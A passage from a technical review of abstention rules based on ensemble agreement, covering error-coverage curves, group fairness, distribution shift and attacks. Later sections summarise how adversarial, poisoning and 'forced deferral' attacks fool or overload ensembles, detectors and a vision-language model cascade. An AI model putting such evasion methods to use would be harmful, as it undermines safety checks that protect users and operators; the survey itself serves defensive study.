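The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten scans of one patient give less information than one scan from each of ten patients, so the interval should come from resampling patients instead of scans. Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, had 9,508 requests to find objects in 141 scanned indoor scenes, and they resampled whole scenes. The thyroid images came without patient identifiers, so Sadib and colleagues couldn't resample by patient or confirm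 that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Error-coverage curves

A single threshold gives one value of v. An error-coverage curve, which many papers call a risk-coverage curve, shows the error at other thresholds. To draw it, we rank the test cases from most to least agreement, calculate the error on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plot these errors against coverage.

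Two reference lines make the curve easier to read. Random abstention gives a flat line at the overall error rate t, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline. Rabanser and Papernot use an ideal ordering, which places every correct prediction before every incorrect one. Its error is zero until coverage reaches 1 − t, and (c − (1 − t))/c at any higher coverage c.

At 85% coverage in the example, random abstention would leave an error rate of 11.6%, the agreement rule leaves 8%, and the ideal ordering would leave no errors. The rule therefore achieves about 31% of the possible reduction in error.

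With 101 hard votes there are only 51 possible levels of agreement, from 0 to 50 dissenters, so the curve moves in steps. All unanimous cases tie, so no threshold on agreement can separate them. The simplest way to compare another score at equal coverage is to find the coverage that the agreement threshold gives, then set the other score's threshold to match it.

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error over all levels of coverage. This area includes coverage levels that nobody would use, and it depends on how accurate the predictor is as well as how well the score ranks its mistakes. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested an ensemble of three models that detect faults in machine bearings. Among four scores calculated from the ensemble's output, disagreement had the worst area (0.445) and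 entropy the best (0.392). A single logistic regression, with predictions ranked by its own confidence, had a better area than all four (0.377). It was also more accurate on the machine speed used for testing, so the areas alone don't show how much of its lead came from better ranking.

In cross-validation, each fold has its own ensemble, so a score of 0.9 may mean different things in different folds. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) therefore calculates the area within each fold and warns that the area for the pooled predictions can be quite different.

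Results for a single threshold should include both error and coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that methods for language models should be compared by their error at the same coverage, because a score that combines the two can improve even if the method gets no better at choosing when to abstain. Tieman and Markou count correct, wrong and unanswered questions per 100, which is hard to misread. In the 2,000-case example, the rule gives 78.2 correct predictions, 6.8 wrong ones and 15 abstentions per 100 cases.

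### Comparing agreement with confidence

To justify training an ensemble, the agreement rule has to beat both random abstention and abstaining on low-confidence examples, which needs only one model.

If both rules use the same predictions and have the same coverage, the difference in their error rates depends only on the cases that one rejects and the other accepts. Suppose a confidence rule also abstains on 300 of the 2,000 cases, including 200 that the agreement rule rejects. The vote is wrong on 20 of the 100 cases that only the agreement rule rejects and on 44 of the 100 that only the confidence rule rejects. The confidence rule therefore removes 24 more mistakes, leaving an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 8% for the agreement rule. The 95% interval for this difference is about 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and estimating it requires labels only for the 200 cases on which the rules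 differ.

Comparing whole curves takes many more labels. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling only the cases where the classifiers' predictions differed was always enough to find the most accurate classifier, but never enough to find the one with the best area under the generalized risk curve. This is because a mistake that all the classifiers make counts for more against a classifier that is confident about it. Finding the classifier with the best area took 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even with the best possible choice of cases. Someone who already knows what coverage they need can avoid most of this labelling.

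In recent tests, confidence has usually done better than disagreement:

| Test | Measure (lower is better) | Disagreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid images, five networks | Area under the curve | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Finding objects, harder requests | Error at 18.4% coverage | 35.3% | 29.4% |

In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, the disagreement score was the divergence between the members' probabilities, and the confidence score was the highest average probability. Ranking images by a single network's confidence gave an area of 0.032, much better than ranking by the ensemble's disagreement and almost as good as ranking by the ensemble's confidence. The full disagreement-based system marked 14 of 3,574 malignant images as not needing a biopsy, compared with about 5 for the confidence-based version. Both sent just under a third of images to a radiologist. The difference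 in missed malignant images is uncertain because the counts are so small.

Zakrzewski and colleagues studied a model that finds an object from a phrase such as "the chair by the window". They measured agreement between the final model and nine versions of it saved earlier in training. This takes little compute, but the versions are very similar to each other. On the 7,749 requests where the scene contained several objects of the right kind, the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. Abstaining when agreement was low reduced this error sharply, but abstaining when the model's confidence was low reduced it more. On the easier requests, with only one such object, agreement ranked mistakes slightly better than confidence did.

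Numerical predictions show a similar pattern. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested ensembles of five models on 20 datasets. On 18 of them, abstaining where the members' predictions were furthest apart worked worse than abstaining where the ensemble's prediction interval was widest.

These results count against disagreement as a score, but an ensemble can still be useful. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, brought the curve closer to the ideal ordering than any single-network alternative they tried. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found a single network "highly competitive" on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, although some ensemble-based methods beat it. Hofman and colleagues ranked images by total uncertainty where a method provided it, rather than by disagreement alone.

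### Results from Cooper and colleagues

Cooper and colleagues ran their 101-model ensembles on ten random splits into training and test data. They kept the threshold at 0.75, so they did not pick it to suit the test results. On Old Adult, with men and women combined, the random forests' error was 17% for single models, 8% on the retained set and about 40% on the abstention set.

The results for men alone show how much the gain depends on the type of model. The "vote, all men" column is an estimate, explained below.

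| Model type | Single model, all men | Vote, all men (estimate) | Vote, retained men | Share of men abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 19.1% | 19.1% | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| Random forest | 21.2% | 19.1% | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.1% | 19.7% | 9.0% | 37.7% |

Logistic regression has low variance because its feature weights change little from one bootstrap sample to the next. The ensemble members therefore make nearly the same predictions, including nearly the same mistakes, and the rule rejects few cases. A decision tree can change a lot when a few records change, so the members of a tree ensemble often disagree. A random forest already averages many trees, so forests disagree less than single trees but more than logistic regressions.

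Results for the super ensemble, whose members each contain 51 models, suggest how much of the fall comes from voting. With random forests, it abstained on only 5.4% of men and was wrong on 17.3% of the rest. If it had also classified the men it abstained on and been wrong on half of them, as the density argument predicts for nearly even splits, its error on all men would have been 0.946 × 17.3% + 0.054 × 50%, or about 19.1%. The table uses the same calculation for the other two types of model.

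By these estimates, voting does not lower the error of logistic regression, but it lowers that of random forests by about 2 points and that of decision trees by about 3. Abstaining then lowers the error by a further 1, 8 and 11 points, respectively. The estimates are rough because a super ensemble may not predict quite like an ordinary vote. But they imply that the vote was wrong on about 40% of the men that the random forests abstained on, which matches the error the paper reports for the whole abstention set.

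The trees had a lower error rate than the forests on retained men, but they also answered fewer cases, so the lower rate alone doesn't make them the better choice. Per 100 men, the forests made 64 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones, while the trees made 57 correct and 6 wrong. Switching from forests to trees would therefore avoid 2 mistakes but add about 9 abstentions. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about 22% as bad as a mistake.

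The rule abstained even more often on COMPAS. With random forests, error fell from about 36% or 37% to between 23% and 24% for both white and non-white people, but the rule abstained on about 54% of each group. With logistic regression, it abstained on only 22% to 23%, and error fell from 33% to between 28% and 29%. These errors were measured at a single threshold, so finding out which type of model does better at equal coverage would require plotting error against coverage for each.

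For some groups, the results are too uncertain to show whether the rule helps. The figures below are for German Credit with logistic regression, with standard deviations across the ten splits.

| | Single model | Retained set | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.3% ± 6.9 | 22.8% ± 8.7 | 20.8% ± 6.6 |
| Men | 24.2% ± 2.9 | 18.2% ± 2.6 | 21.2% ± 2.7 |

For women, error fell by half a percentage point when the rule abstained on a fifth of the predictions, but the result varied far more than that between splits. The rule may have reduced error, had no effect or increased it. The standard deviation across splits of the change in error within each split would be more informative than these separate figures, because both error rates come from the same test set and may rise and fall together.

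### Which mistakes remain

A lower error rate can hide a change in the kind of mistake. On Taiwan Credit, a dataset for predicting which credit card customers will default, Cooper and colleagues report that abstaining on 56.7% of examples reduced the error rate of decision trees for women from 26.8% to 9.6%. But almost all the remaining mistakes were missed defaults.

The paper reports false positives, false negatives and positive predictions as shares of all the women in a set, which is enough to calculate how many defaulters the models missed.

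| | Women who defaulted | Predicted correctly | Missed | Share of defaulters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees, all women | 20.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 59% |
| Super ensemble, 6.7% abstained on | 19.2% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 64% |
| Ordinary ensemble, 56.7% abstained on | 11.4% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 79% |

Abstaining made the ensemble more accurate overall but worse at finding defaulters among the women it classified. Most customers don't default, so the trees agree most easily on "no default", and the rule abstains on most cases where some trees predict a default. A bank that relied on the retained predictions would miss about four in five of the defaulters among the retained cases.

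The results were similar on German Credit with decision trees. The rule abstained on 65.2% of both men and women, and cut the error from about 32% to under 10%. Of the remaining predictions, 99.6% of those for women and 97.7% of those for men were positive. Labelling every retained applicant positive would have been almost as accurate.

A test should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately, and compare the retained predictions with always predicting the more common label.

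### When abstaining helps one group and harms another

The rule can also abstain on some groups much more than others. With random forests on Old Adult, it abstained on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw large differences in other datasets, and they argue that uneven abstention can be better than making more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions about one group. Whether it is better depends on what happens to the people who get no prediction.

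The difference between men's and women's error rates fell from 12.2 points to 6.5, but the ratio of men's error rate to women's rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.5.

A rule that abstains equally often across groups defined by one characteristic may not do so for another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. Equalising the rates across year groups would require a separate threshold for each.

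A threshold chosen on pooled cases can also keep a larger share of easy cases than hard ones. When Zakrzewski and colleagues required unanimous agreement, they kept about 60% of the easier requests but only 18% of the harder ones, so the easier requests rose from 19% of the dataset to about 43% of the retained set. Part of any fall in overall error then comes from answering fewer hard requests, so error has to be measured separately for each kind of request.

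The most serious risk is that abstaining raises a group's error. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the condition but no tube, who may still need treatment.

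Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed:

- In photographs labelled by hair colour, its accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- In the X-rays and two other datasets, its accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
- In a language task, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while that of the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

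Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, defined as the model's confidence, with a minus sign when the model is wrong. For a two-class ensemble whose confidence score is the majority's lead, this is the same as Domingos's margin. Their experiments used a network's own confidence and a score from repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random, but the theory also applies to ensemble agreement.

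Let F(x) be the share of a group's predictions with a margin of x or less. A rule that abstains when confidence is below τ retains correct predictions with margins above τ and wrong ones with margins below −τ. The error on the group's retained cases is therefore:

F(−τ) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Jones and colleagues prove that if the margins are symmetric around their mean and meet a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold never lowers the group's accuracy when accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never raises it when accuracy at full coverage is below 50%. Normal distributions and many other common ones meet the shape condition.

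For example, suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 in a majority group and −0.25 in a minority group. Suppose also that the rule abstains when confidence is below 1.

| | Share of cases | Coverage | Error, all cases | Error, retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 90% | 52% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| Minority group | 10% | 33% | 59.9% | 68.2% |
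| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20.3% | 8.6% |

The rule cuts the overall error by more than half (last row), but this figure hides a problem in the minority group, where the most confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

Accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that abstaining helps if the margins aren't symmetric. In the X-rays and in a dataset of bird photographs, the worst group's accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, but its margins had a long tail of confident mistakes. Its accuracy rose and then fell as coverage shrank. In an ensemble, such a tail would be a cluster of errors that most members share.

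Jones and colleagues also ask how each group would fare if abstention ignored group differences. As a reference, they keep the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real rule does, but choose them at random from all the right and wrong predictions in the dataset. In the example, this would lower the minority group's error from 59.9% to about 35%, whereas the real rule raises it to 68.2%. In their experiments, the worst group did substantially worse under the real rule than under this reference, even where abstaining raised its accuracy.

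*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can widen existing disparities between groups when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented ones. In an income-prediction task, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases improved overall performance but left a gap of 40 percentage points between the false-negative rates of white men and black women. A method that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points.

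Changing the threshold can't help a group whose confident predictions are mostly wrong, so the model has to be trained differently. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error measure for whichever group was doing worst. This made the groups' accuracies at full coverage much more similar, and abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst group as well as on average. The method requires group labels for the training data, which aren't always available.

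## Shifted inputs and deliberate attacks

A test on labelled examples shows how an abstention rule performs on cases like those examples. The cases may later change, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender starts receiving applications from another country. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Suppose the rule in the 2,000-case example passes its test and the inputs then change. The second and third rows are two hypothetical outcomes.

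| | Coverage | Error on retained cases |
|---|---|---|
| When tested | 85% | 8% |
| After a shift that makes the members scatter | 30% | 10% |
| After a shift that leads the members to the same mistakes | 85% | 30% |

If the members' predictions scatter, the fallback's workload rises from 300 cases to 1,400. This is easy to notice because measuring coverage doesn't require labels. In the last row, coverage stays the same, so only fresh labels would reveal that the error rate has almost quadrupled.

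Decision trees can easily fail in the second way. Suppose every tree in an ensemble learned from patients aged 20 to 70. A tree can split only between ages in its data, so it treats a 95-year-old like a 70-year-old with the same other features. All the trees do this, so they can agree on a prediction for someone unlike any patient in the data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. Researchers therefore have to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

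Corruption increased disagreement in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), which had three networks with different random seeds outline the tumours in 271 corrupted brain scans. Severe blur raised disagreement by about 31% and severe bias, an artificial distortion of brightness, by about 23%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. Disagreement was a better sign that the scans had changed than of where the mistakes were, and it became less useful for locating mistakes within a scan as the corruption got worse.

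Agreement can also help compare models after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used agreement to predict how well models would perform on two shifted image datasets. The models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy, but the predicted rankings still correlated with the true ones at 0.926 and 0.979. These correlations measure how well agreement ranks whole models, not the cases within one ensemble.

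### Bearing faults at a new speed

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* shows what can happen to agreement when operating conditions change. It uses a random forest, a set of boosted trees and a logistic regression to classify short vibration recordings as normal or as one of three faults. The training recordings came from machines running at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, and the test recordings came from machines running at 1,000.

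The ensemble averages the models' probabilities and outputs the most probable label. The table groups the test recordings by how many of the three models individually chose that label.

| Models that agree with the ensemble | Recordings | Share of total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,655 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 3,203 | 54.7% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 976 | 16.7% | 66.9% |
| 0 | 25 | 0.4% | 64.0% |
| All recordings | 5,859 | 100% | 59.4% |

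Predicting only when all three models agreed would have cut the error rate from 59.4% to 28.7%, but the ensemble would have abstained on 72% of recordings. Requiring only two models to agree would have raised coverage to 83% and error to 57.8%, which is hardly better than never abstaining.

Error also didn't rise steadily as agreement fell. It was highest when two models agreed with the ensemble and slightly lower when only one did, though that last group had 25 recordings, too few to conclude much from. This may be because the models weren't equally accurate. Logistic regression was right on 57.9% of recordings, compared with 30.1% for the random forest and 40.7% for the boosted trees, so the two tree-based models could often outweigh its correct answers. When the researchers held out 800 revolutions per minute instead, logistic regression was right 70.9% of the time and the ensemble only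 27.1%.

An earlier version of the study used an ordinary test, with the speeds mixed at random between training and test data, and its accuracy was 82.6%. That version had other flaws, including overlapping recordings in the training and test sets. Someone who relied on it would have expected an error rate of about 17% without any abstention, but at the new speed the error rate was 28.7% even on unanimous cases.

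These figures come from the easiest of the three speeds to predict. When the held-out speed was 600, overall accuracy was only 24.7%. The figures also rest on fewer than 5,859 independent recordings, because neighbouring recordings overlap by half and all of them come from four files.

Disagreement between models that used different features was a clearer sign of unfamiliar data than the original ensemble's entropy-based scores. The researchers trained one logistic regression on the shape of the vibration over time and another on its frequencies. The two agreed on 52.6% of recordings from the original source but on only 2.9% of recordings from a different laboratory. The original ensemble's entropy-based scores fell on the recordings from the different laboratory, which would normally indicate greater certainty. At the new speed, the divergence between the two regressions also ranked the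 first regression's mistakes better than that regression's own entropy did (areas under the error-coverage curve of 0.287 and 0.365, where lower is better).

### Attacks that fool several members at once

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because an input that fools a similar model, called a surrogate, often fools the real one too. This property is called transferability. If the input fools most members of an ensemble in a two-class task, those members all give the same wrong label, so the abstention rule accepts the wrong answer.

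Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested attacks on network intrusion detectors. Eight kinds of attack, all built against one neural network, made malicious traffic pass as normal 41% of the time on average. An ensemble trained on adversarial examples cut this to 3%. That result doesn't cover attacks aimed directly at the retrained ensemble, and Alatawi cites mixed evidence on whether ensembles help without adversarial training.

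Attacks transfer more easily between models with a common design. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) altered driving images to fool one object detector, and its accuracy score fell from 30.2 to 0.18. On the same images, the score of a model that used the same underlying network for a different task fell from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of a detector built on another type of network fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

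Varied members are therefore harder to fool together, but an attacker can also use variety. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) breaks down an attack's failure to transfer by analogy with the bias-variance decomposition. Its theory supports building attacks on several strong, diverse models.

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead. If all members learn from the same poisoned records, they can learn the same mistake, and bootstrapping offers little protection. If 100 of 10,000 training records are false, a bootstrap sample will contain 100 false records on average, counting repeats, and about 95% of samples will contain between 80 and 120.

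Training each member on a separate part of the data would limit the damage from records an attacker adds. Suppose there are 101 parts, each record's content alone determines its part, and training is deterministic. Each added record can then change at most one member. A vote of 80 to 21 would survive any 29 added records, since reversing it requires changing 30 members. However, each member would learn from only about 1% of the data.

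### Using disagreement to detect attacks

An attack that fools only some members of an ensemble may be detectable from their disagreement. How well this works depends on whether the attacker knows about the check. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Three recent studies tested both detection by disagreement and this weakness, to different degrees.

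Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of two models, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. Their consistency score is high when both models find the same objects in the same places.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second network to check an image classifier. The second network starts as a copy of the classifier, so the two aren't an independent ensemble, and it is then trained on attacks designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the second network gives too little probability to the classifier's label.

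*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combined the disagreement among six intrusion detectors with their entropy and a measure of how unusual the traffic was.

| Test | Did the attacker know of the detector? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, attack on one model | No | Attacked images ranked as more suspicious than clean ones up to 99.9% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues, attack on both models and the check | Yes | 95% on the same measure |
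| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, small limit on the change to each pixel | Yes | 57% of attacks passed |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, limit on the total change | Yes | 96% of attacks passed |
| Olukola and Rahimi, three standard attacks | No | 1.8% to 14% of attacks flagged |
| Olukola and Rahimi, two attacks aimed at the score | Yes | 3.1% and 5.0% of attacks flagged |

The first study's results are the most encouraging. The informed attacker raised the consistency score from 0.1 or less to 0.52, still well short of the 0.91 for clean images. But these results may not carry over to ordinary classification, because two fooled object detectors can still disagree about the number, location and labels of the objects, while two fooled models in a two-class task must give the same wrong label.

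The figures from Vashagh and Razavi-Far are for CIFAR-10 and count only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. Without the special training, 99.8% of attacks with a per-pixel limit passed, so adding a second model gave almost no protection. The special training used only attacks with a per-pixel limit, which may be why so many other kinds of attack passed, although only 38% of them did on another dataset. Confidence gave about as little protection as a second model without the special training. When the attacker targeted a detector based on the classifier's highest probability, 99.4% of attacks passed. A score that ranks ordinary mistakes well may therefore be useless against someone trying to manipulate it.

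Olukola and Rahimi report that their combined score ranked attacked traffic above clean traffic 94.2% of the time on average. But they set the threshold to flag 10% of clean traffic, and at that threshold the score flagged less than 10% of attacked traffic for four of the five attacks in the table. None of the three signals alone did much better than chance at ranking attacked traffic above clean traffic (13.8% to 54.9%). The two informed attacks were also weak tests, since neither lowered the suspicion score.

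Trying to keep the ensemble members in agreement may weaken an attack. *AdROD* (2026) defends the object detectors in self-driving cars with an ensemble of generated models. An attacker designed patches to hide objects and to reduce disagreement among a set of surrogate models. Reducing disagreement did not make the attack stronger, and weighting agreement too heavily made the patches worse at hiding objects.

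Even one dissenting model can be useful when an attack fools only some of the ensemble. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested groups of up to seven spam detectors on disguised messages. A minority rule, which lets a few detectors mark a message as spam, was 94.9% to 99.7% accurate against three disguises, including extra spaces and invisible characters. A consensus rule was 5.1% accurate against invisible characters. The detectors must therefore have disagreed on most of those messages, and a strict abstention rule would have sent them to a reviewer.

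### Forcing the rule to abstain

Sometimes the attacker wants to cause disagreement. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a cheap model answers questions about images and passes low-confidence cases to an expensive model. The attacker adds a patterned border to an image, which lowers the cheap model's confidence but leaves the picture readable. The attacker has access to the cheap model, or a similar one, but doesn't know which confidence score or threshold the system uses.

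Nearly all the altered images went to the expensive model, even when the threshold would normally send only a small share. One of the scores measured agreement as the average word overlap among five sampled answers. On one set of questions, it fell from 0.55 to 0.30 for one cheap model and from 0.48 to 0.24 for another. A border designed on one dataset also worked on two others, and compressing the images didn't reliably remove its effect.

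In this case the attacker gets better answers at the provider's expense. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 74% to 90% for a system that normally passed on 10% of questions. The same method could overload a fallback. If a system normally refers 10% of cases, and a fifth of its traffic is attacks that it always refers, it will refer 28% overall. Human reviewers with almost three times as many cases may work faster and make more mistakes, including on the genuine ones. If the system approves any case that nobody has time to review, an attacker can get approval by provoking disagreement.

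An attacker may also want to influence who receives a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks on systems that choose among several experts. One attack sends cases to less accurate experts, and another sends them to the attacker's associate, who earns money from each case. A test of the rule under attack should therefore count referrals as well as wrong predictions.

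### Certified robustness

Agreement on an input doesn't limit what the members will predict if someone changes it slightly. All 101 members may label one image correctly and all agree on a wrong label for another that looks identical.

Randomized smoothing, a voting method, does provide such a limit. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all with the same model and outputs the most common label. It abstains if the top label's lead is too small to be sure which label is most common.

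The limit exists because two similar inputs produce largely the same range of noisy copies. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an attacker moves the input by a distance r (the square root of the summed squared changes). Any label's expected share of the votes can then change by at most:

2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r is half of σ, this is about 20 percentage points. Suppose a label wins 80 of 100 noisy votes. With 95% confidence, its expected share is at least 71%, so it would still be at least 51% for any input within distance r. No attack within that distance could then make another label the most common one.

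This certifies that the majority label is stable, but not that it is correct. It also doesn't cover changes larger than the limit. An attack within the limit could still force abstention by reducing the majority label's expected share to 51%, because 100 noisy copies would then rarely be enough to establish a majority.

Black and colleagues borrowed the binomial test for their selective ensembles from work on randomized smoothing. The votes in these ensembles come from differently trained models rather than from noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee does not protect against deliberate changes to the input.
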